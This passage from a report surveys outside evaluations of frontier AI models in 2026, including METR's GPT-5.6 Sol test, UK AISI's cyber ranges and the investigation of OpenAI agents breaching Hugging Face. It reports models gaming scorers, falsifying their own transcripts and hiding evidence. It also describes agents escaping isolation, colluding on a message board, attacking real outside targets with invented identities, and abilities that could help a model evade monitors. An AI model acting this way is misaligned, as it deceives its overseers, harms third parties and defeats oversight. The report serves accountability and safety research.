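METR again relied on OpenAI's assurances when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's next major coding model. METR says many of its checks depended on OpenAI confirming that METR had not missed any elicitation techniques. These evaluations therefore combine an outside test with claims from OpenAI that METR has mostly not verified.

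The timing of the GPT-5 test also limited its use. METR was looking for dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model sabotaging research or thieves copying the weights. If METR had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act on it would have passed before METR received access. The Future of Life Institute's comparison records that the outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff.

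OpenAI controlled much of what was published. Its usual non-disclosure agreement and right of approval applied to the pre-release work. OpenAI also wrote its own summary of the findings for the system card, checked its accuracy with METR and had the final say over the text. But METR did publish its full report, and evaluators could also test the released model independently and publish without permission.

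### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. OpenAI had supplied both the final version of the model and a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), along with access to the raw chain of thought. It also sent updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent. METR's post does not include the length of the test.

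METR began to measure Sol's time horizon on its newer, larger suite and found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to score its work. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR notes that its prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

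Cheating had already affected one of METR's earlier results. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a horizon of about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about 6 hours once METR's reviewers had disqualified the successes that came from exploiting the scoring. With Sol, the way METR treated these runs mattered far more:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
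| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each treatment has a flaw. Counting the runs in which Sol cheated as failures assumes that it could not have completed the task honestly, but a model might cheat just because that is easier. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Without those tasks, METR had little basis for estimating the task length at which Sol's success rate falls. The upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

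METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. The highest was also far beyond the range where METR considers the suite reliable.

### What one published figure would have suggested

Someone who followed METR's results would probably have compared Sol with the trend in time horizons. METR's spring 2026 chart put GPT-5's horizon at about 3 hours, a little above the original estimate. If horizons kept doubling every four months, a model released in late June 2026 would reach about 19 hours.

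A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would have thought that Sol was slightly behind the trend and roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. An insurer or regulator would have had no new reason for concern. The interval of 5 to 40 hours would have made the result look uncertain but not unusual.

If METR had published only the 71-hour figure, Sol would have seemed almost four times as capable as expected, with a 50% chance of completing work that takes a skilled person nearly two weeks. If METR had published only the 270-hour figure, readers would have believed that AI had suddenly leapt ahead. A decision about scoring accounts for the entire gap between the lowest and highest figures, which equals about a year and a half of progress at the four-month doubling rate.

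The confidence interval does not show how much the estimate depends on the scoring rule, because it is calculated under a single rule. The interval around 11.3 hours excludes the 71 hours that METR got under another rule. Publishing all three figures and explaining how they arose was therefore much more useful than publishing only the standard figure with its interval.

### How METR judged the risk without a reliable measurement

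METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because METR could not rely on the time horizon, it based this judgement on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

This is weaker support than METR had for GPT-5. The benchmark scores came from the developer. The trend is a reasonable guide to what a new model will be like, but it can't show whether this model departs from it, which is one of the main things a pre-release test should establish. The conclusion may well be correct, but METR's own measurements contributed little to the evidence about how capable Sol was.

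METR concluded from its own observations, and from incidents OpenAI had reported to it, that Sol tended to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour. In one kind of incident, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these fairly obvious problems, because this suggested that OpenAI would probably also notice worse ones, such as a model that systematically seeks power. METR credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring internal use of the model and with not training against the model's chain of thought, since such training could have taught Sol to hide its intentions.

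METR acknowledges a weakness in this argument. A company that catches clumsy misbehaviour may still miss skilful misbehaviour, and a future model that shows fewer problems may just have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that outsiders can't tell from a traditional pre-release test whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR has since had some access of this kind in its company-wide assessments.

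### OpenAI's playbook and the terms METR had

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook, published four weeks before METR's results for Sol, describes what OpenAI thinks a good third-party evaluation should contain. OpenAI wants evaluators to begin by stating which of three kinds of claim they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold up, or how it compares with other models.

The right "harness", OpenAI's word for the scaffolding around a model, depends on the claim being tested. To compare models fairly, an evaluator should keep the harness and the budget fixed. To find out the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might build. OpenAI cites tests by UK AISI in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance on simulated network attacks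 by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the upper limit, so the tests did not establish the most that could be achieved with a larger budget.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for five problems that can distort a score: the model exploiting the scoring, refusing tasks, having seen the answers before or sandbagging, and the tasks being broken. It recommends reporting how any confirmed cases affected the result. In one check relevant to sandbagging, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered correctly, which suggests it wasn't sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, which makes the correct answers harder to interpret.

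METR's Sol evaluation follows much of this advice. METR identified the versions it tested, described the cheating and showed how each way of handling it changed the score, but it did not report a budget in tokens or attempts. The measure also does not match the claim, because OpenAI itself uses the time horizon as an example of a standardised comparison, while a conclusion that a model falls below a danger threshold is about the most the model can do. Under the playbook, evaluators would test that conclusion with the strongest available harness, which is why OpenAI asks them to run its models through Codex at least once.

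The playbook gives much less guidance on independence. It contains no minimum testing time and no rule about who may approve or block publication, although its list of details to disclose is subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". METR's terms were weakest in these areas. METR conducted the Sol evaluation under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before METR could publish it.

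METR considers some review reasonable, since developers will share technical secrets only if they can stop evaluators from accidentally revealing them. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material, not unwelcome conclusions, and it reports that the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. METR could publish anything based only on information that was now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If the benchmark scores behind METR's main conclusion were not public, OpenAI could have legally blocked that conclusion.

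METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An evaluator could follow every recommendation in the playbook and still be unable to publish an alarming result. Later that year, METR obtained somewhat better terms from Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could at least disclose that the company had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them.

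### Where measurement stood in November 2026

METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report on METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help measure models that solve nearly all the old ones, but they don't by themselves stop a model from cheating.

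Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and most of METR's earlier tasks could be checked this way. A long time horizon on those tasks was therefore poor evidence that a model could run a research project, which involves deciding what is worth trying.

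OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam argues from data like these, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's chart greatly exaggerates the length of the tasks AI can handle in real research. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI estimated these success rates itself and used different tasks. But even METR's lowest figure for Sol, 11.3 hours, is well above the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeeded half the time four months later.

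The November update covers public models, so it avoids some of the constraints on the Sol evaluation. METR can test a released model without an invitation, and OpenAI's terms for GPT-5 allowed evaluators to publish such work without approval. But the results come only after the public and the developer's own staff have started using the model.

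## Government testing of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

METR needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its results for GPT-5.6 Sol. As a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more standing than a small nonprofit like METR, and its staff can draw on intelligence about real attackers. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it also depends on developers' consent. Its main tests in 2026 included those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

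### Access by agreement

AISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary arrangements. It has announced collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, in May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft. In return, the developers get free expert help. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) mentions that developers benefit from feedback on specific attacks, which they can then block, and from public confidence in claims that an outsider has checked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also lists increased adoption of AI as a benefit, which gives developers a commercial reason to take part.

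These arrangements give AISI much more access than an ordinary account does. It can switch off the filters that block hacking requests, and it could read GPT-6 Astra's raw chain of thought. But it doesn't always get enough time. In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing. The first is automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these find something worrying, AISI moves on to more manual tests, which take another week or two, and then to expert red-teaming and studies with human participants, which can take several weeks. A developer that is about to launch may not wait for the last tier. AISI described its testing time with Astra as limited, and it could not complete one planned set of tests.

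AISI's priorities in 2024 were chemical, biological and hacking misuse, effects on society, autonomous AI systems, and the strength of safeguards. It has since added tests of whether models sabotage research or attack targets they were not told to attack. AISI does not certify any model as safe because it considers the science too immature.

### What AISI publishes

AISI published its first test results in May 2024, without naming the leading models it had tested. By October it had carried out several pre-release tests, but it published its first reports on named models only in November and December. These covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it had tested jointly with its US counterpart. The public therefore learned little about the earlier pre-release tests.

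By 2026 AISI was regularly publishing results for named models, mostly about hacking. It has published no comparable series on biology or chemistry, though it treats both as priorities. It probably shares those results privately with developers and other parts of government, because a detailed account of what a model gets right could help someone build a weapon. Outsiders who follow AISI's posts will therefore know far more about hacking risks than about biological or chemical ones.

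Other results are made public only in the developer's system card. AISI also publishes methods. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes some of its alignment tests, and anyone can use Inspect, the software AISI uses to run its tests.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI tests hacking ability in two ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a weakness in one target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, the model must chain many such steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

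AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, none of which had been solved by any model before April 2025.

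AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, and it completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at this range. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The results on a second range, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", are better evidence of an improvement, because the newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had solved it before.

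AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. It did not claim more because the range had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On the other hand, performance was still rising at AISI's cap of 100 million tokens per attempt, as it was in the AISI tests that OpenAI's playbook cites.

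AISI responded by building harder ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the hardest so far, "Zero Energy", which AISI built with the US security company SpecterOps. It has much stronger protections than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route through it. In results published on December 1, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the range's most sensitive section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, less than half the cost of one by GPT-6 Astra.

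The counts differ far too much from Sol's for chance to explain the gap, but several features made the range easier than AISI intended or than a real network would be. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. One of the standard Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The range had automated defences but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also pointed out that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

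The Zero Energy result supports the "Critical" cybersecurity rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September. This is OpenAI's highest rating, and it means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's word for this until December, by which time people had been using the model for months.

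### The July runs on the live internet

On July 21, 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, for example by acting outside the permitted scope of a task. A week later, its security team found that agents in one of its tests had gone much further.

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulated networks, but they had access to the live internet to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 runs took 19 actions that went beyond the test, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

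In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that others rely on. It targeted a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the action from succeeding.

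Going by the figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. The conditions were also unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules, although other agents overstepped when they had everything they needed. The agents' instructions did not forbid using the internet against outside targets. AISI also can't tell when the agents believed they were dealing with real people. The runs do prove that such behaviour is possible, since it happened on the live internet.

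AISI disclosed the activity publicly on August 4, a week after discovering it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents the same day. OpenAI's published account of the AISI runs agrees with AISI's on Sol's two actions and on the missing instruction about internet use.

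The episode also shows that an evaluator can create risks. AISI admitted that it had kept allowing internet access by default as models grew more capable, and that nobody was monitoring the test in a way that could have stopped the agents as they acted. It has since said that staff must justify internet access for each test, and it planned an outside review by METR. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access.

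### GPT-6 Astra and the two accounts of one test

AISI then built a test around this kind of incident to see whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside software that had nothing to do with its task. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Everything was simulated, including the outside software, and other language models generated the responses to Astra's actions.

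OpenAI summarised the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3. AISI published its own post on September 28, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes. The two accounts differ in important details:

| | System card | AISI's post |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, original instructions | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 29.2% of runs |
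| GPT-5.6 Sol, original instructions | No figure | 6.3% of runs |
| GPT-5.5, original instructions | No figure | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, instructions that rule out the internet | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) | Occasional complete attacks |
| Asking for permission | Astra did so in 81% of cases | Astra often did; the older models never did |

AISI's figure for Astra is more than double the one in the system card. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the set-up may have changed, or AISI may have counted attacks differently. Someone who had read only the system card would have thought the behaviour much rarer.

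The missing comparison with Sol matters more, because OpenAI states at the start of the card that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In AISI's test, Astra attacked outside targets more than four times as often as Sol. AISI may not have had the figures for Sol in time for the card, but for nearly four weeks readers could not have known that an outside test contradicted OpenAI's general claim in at least one setting.

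OpenAI's evidence for the claim was a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, in which its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI's replay covered everyday programming, while the other test was a nearly impossible hacking task. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

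It is also unclear whether Astra would behave in the real world as it did in the simulation. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had worked out that nothing was real, the 29.2% would be much less worrying. AISI is concerned because, in earlier incidents, models from another developer wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted outside their scope. Astra might make the same mistake. Its requests for permission are not very reassuring either, because it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply, even when its reasoning showed that it recognised the reply as automated.

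The attacks almost disappeared under stricter instructions. This is the most useful finding for anyone who runs such agents, since it is easy to state clearly what is off limits. A rate of 2 in 500 still matters for a model that may carry out millions of tasks, although few of them will resemble this one.

OpenAI's card also included AISI's findings on monitoring. AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing out any reasoning, and estimated its time horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about what its chain of thought should look like in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, because it could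 not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. It found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. OpenAI published outside findings that were unfavourable to its model, but the comparison with Sol on unsanctioned attacks would have most directly challenged the card's opening claims.

### What the switched-off safeguards mean for the released product

AISI turned off at least some of the developers' safeguards in most of these tests:

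| Test | Developer's safeguards | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Not stated in AISI's post | Access to the simulated network |
| Seven models, July | Cyber classifiers off | Live |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Cyber classifiers off | Simulated |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Cyber safeguards off | Off |

AISI described switching off cyber classifiers, the filters against hacking, as standard in its cyber testing, so they were probably off in April too.

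The results on the two ranges therefore measure what an attacker could do with the model after getting past its safeguards. Ordinary customers of GPT-6 Astra get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with added filters and a monitor that watches its use of tools. The risk from the released product depends on how hard these safeguards are to defeat, which neither range was designed to measure. AISI has tested this separately, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique for breaking even the best-defended systems. Developers can fix the weaknesses that such work exposes, but determined attackers may find others.

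Safeguards on one company's model also can't prevent the misuse of other models that will soon have the same abilities. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. If that gap holds, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra could be available between January and April 2027.

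The July and September tests concern a different danger, that a model attacks someone without its user asking it to. According to AISI, OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the attacks seen in September, so the 29.2% rate overstates how likely a customer's agent is to complete one. But the classifiers only block the action, and the model may still attempt it. The developer's staff and approved testers are the people most exposed to an unfiltered model. AISI's July incident and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that month both happened under those conditions.

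### The US record

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, also relies on voluntary agreements. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2024 it agreed with AISI to test models jointly and share access and findings, which led to the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In July 2026 the two institutes also published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it behind the leading closed US models in hacking ability. Kimi K3 has open weights, so governments can test it without the developer's cooperation.

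OpenAI was among the first companies to sign agreements with both institutes. By September 2025 CAISI had been testing its models for more than a year, in hacking, chemistry, biology and other areas relevant to national security. The best-documented result is from CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and about half the time the attack let it take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

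This is stronger evidence about a real product than a test with the safeguards off, because CAISI had to defeat the protections that customers relied on. This kind of test was missing for most of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. However, the account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to present the work as a success for its security, and it omits how many attacks CAISI tried and whether other problems remained.

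NIST has also left at least one completed study unpublished. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in which about 40 researchers attacked AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, says that the researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a tool for generating video avatars. Llama, for instance, gave out information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in certain languages other than English.

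NIST never published the report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said such studies were already very difficult to publish under President Biden, so the change of government may not fully explain the decision. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI plan called for the same kind of testing.

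Readers can learn little about risk from the number 139 alone. Some of the methods may have been trivial variations and others serious, and readers would need the report to tell them apart. The researchers also tried out NIST's own guidance for assessing AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to use. Other organisations that rely on the guidance could have learned from that criticism. Company representatives attended the exercise, so they had a chance to see the flaws in their products, but their customers did not.

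## The six-day outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got out. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

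Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to its August technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on July 19. It concluded the next day that its agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this on July 21. A week later METR called for independent investigations of such incidents, and on July 29 it reached an agreement with OpenAI to carry one out.

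### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They describe their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could investigate seven questions agreed beforehand:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
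- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the benchmark itself contributed to the behaviour

OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13.

The investigators could not query the main model involved, an unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data from the company. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

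METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. These terms were still better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because METR could open its report by saying whether the redactions mattered.

### Why two days became six

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first provided about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 others, along with a full copy of a message board that the agents had improvised. The copy arrived late on the last day.

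On their second visit, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete. They took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace only three, so most of the attack was probably missing from their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then assembled a fuller set, which it had earlier chosen not to do because of the time required.

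For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that used the board. The investigators could now link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their data.

The extra data changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the work had ended after two days, as planned, METR could not have reported this or given a reliable count of the agents that took part.

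### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those 700 were only a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others never found the board. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined. The 90% figure is more relevant to the risk from agents that can communicate.

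Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited with the flaw the agent is told to use. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task, but they assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. They attacked another company partly to get around this scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

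The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part for this reason, but ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records of the agent's actions. All the cases METR found were small tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and METR found little reasoning about how to deceive people.

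### How firm is METR's reading of the motive?

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR based its conclusion on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and labelled their apparent reasons, often giving one agent several labels.

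| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts barely favour one explanation over the other. METR's reading depends more on a second classification, in which Sol picked each agent's main motive. Sol labelled about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart. Agents that joined at the peak may also have had different reasons from those that started the attack. METR's reading is plausible,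 but many agents may still have been mostly after answers. OpenAI still describes the agents as looking for models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks.

An agent that steals answers makes a test score meaningless, but one that studies how to fool whoever checks its work poses a wider risk because it could also undermine the monitoring that developers rely on after release.

### What rests on logs and what on OpenAI's word

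METR usually marks the points where it relied on OpenAI's statements, so readers can separate the two kinds of evidence.

| Conclusion | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files | Copy of the main message board | OpenAI made the copy after agents had gained the power to alter the board |
| About 700 joined the attack | Transcripts | An AI model classified them |
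| Agents knew they were out of scope | Their written reasoning | METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | AI search of the transcripts | The search could have missed cases |
| The transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI's word | METR saw no sign of redaction but couldn't verify this |
| The main model was not intended for release | OpenAI's word | METR could not check whether it would help train later products |
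| No critical steps were missing from the record between June 26 and July 6 | OpenAI's word | METR saw one transcript from this period |

Even the conclusions based on logs depend heavily on AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from a chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

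Sol was also under investigation because it powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code with a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore much less well supported than the count of messages. METR also points out that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

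### The questions out of reach

METR could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The terms of the investigation also excluded the agents' other targets, the full extent of the damage, OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans to prevent another breach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted such investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, but acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

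The investigators couldn't query the main model, so they couldn't run experiments on it, such as giving it solvable tasks or telling it explicitly to leave outside systems alone. When AISI later gave GPT-6 Astra stricter instructions, the attacks almost disappeared. METR could establish what the agents did in July but had little basis for estimating how often the same model would do it again.

METR and Redwood were the only outsiders to publish an analysis of the agents' reasoning based on OpenAI's records. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls their work the sole external investigation of the breach. That is true only in this narrow sense, because OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and Hugging Face published its own account.

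### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day as METR's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' is 91. OpenAI had drawn on the investigators' work, but they did not see its report before publication, and checking it was not part of their assignment.

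The reports answer different questions. METR concentrates on the agents' behaviour in July, while OpenAI also describes the warning signs its staff had missed:

- On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it.
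- On July 5, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed the tests with new protections. The agents started another message board the next day.

OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication. These facts are better evidence of how well OpenAI can control its models than anything in METR's report. They are believable because they embarrass the company, but no outsider has confirmed that the list is complete.

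OpenAI also says it trained the research model while agents had access to a message board and the internet. Training may therefore have rewarded the model for using them. METR could have examined this possibility if its terms had covered the causes of the behaviour.

### What OpenAI's feedback changed

OpenAI commented on drafts four times in August. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The investigators stood by their findings, but Reuters reports that they also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

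METR discloses these changes and also admits to a conflict. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions.

METR states at the start that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions "except where explicitly noted". One noted redaction removed context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. That context could help readers judge whether other models might behave the same way.

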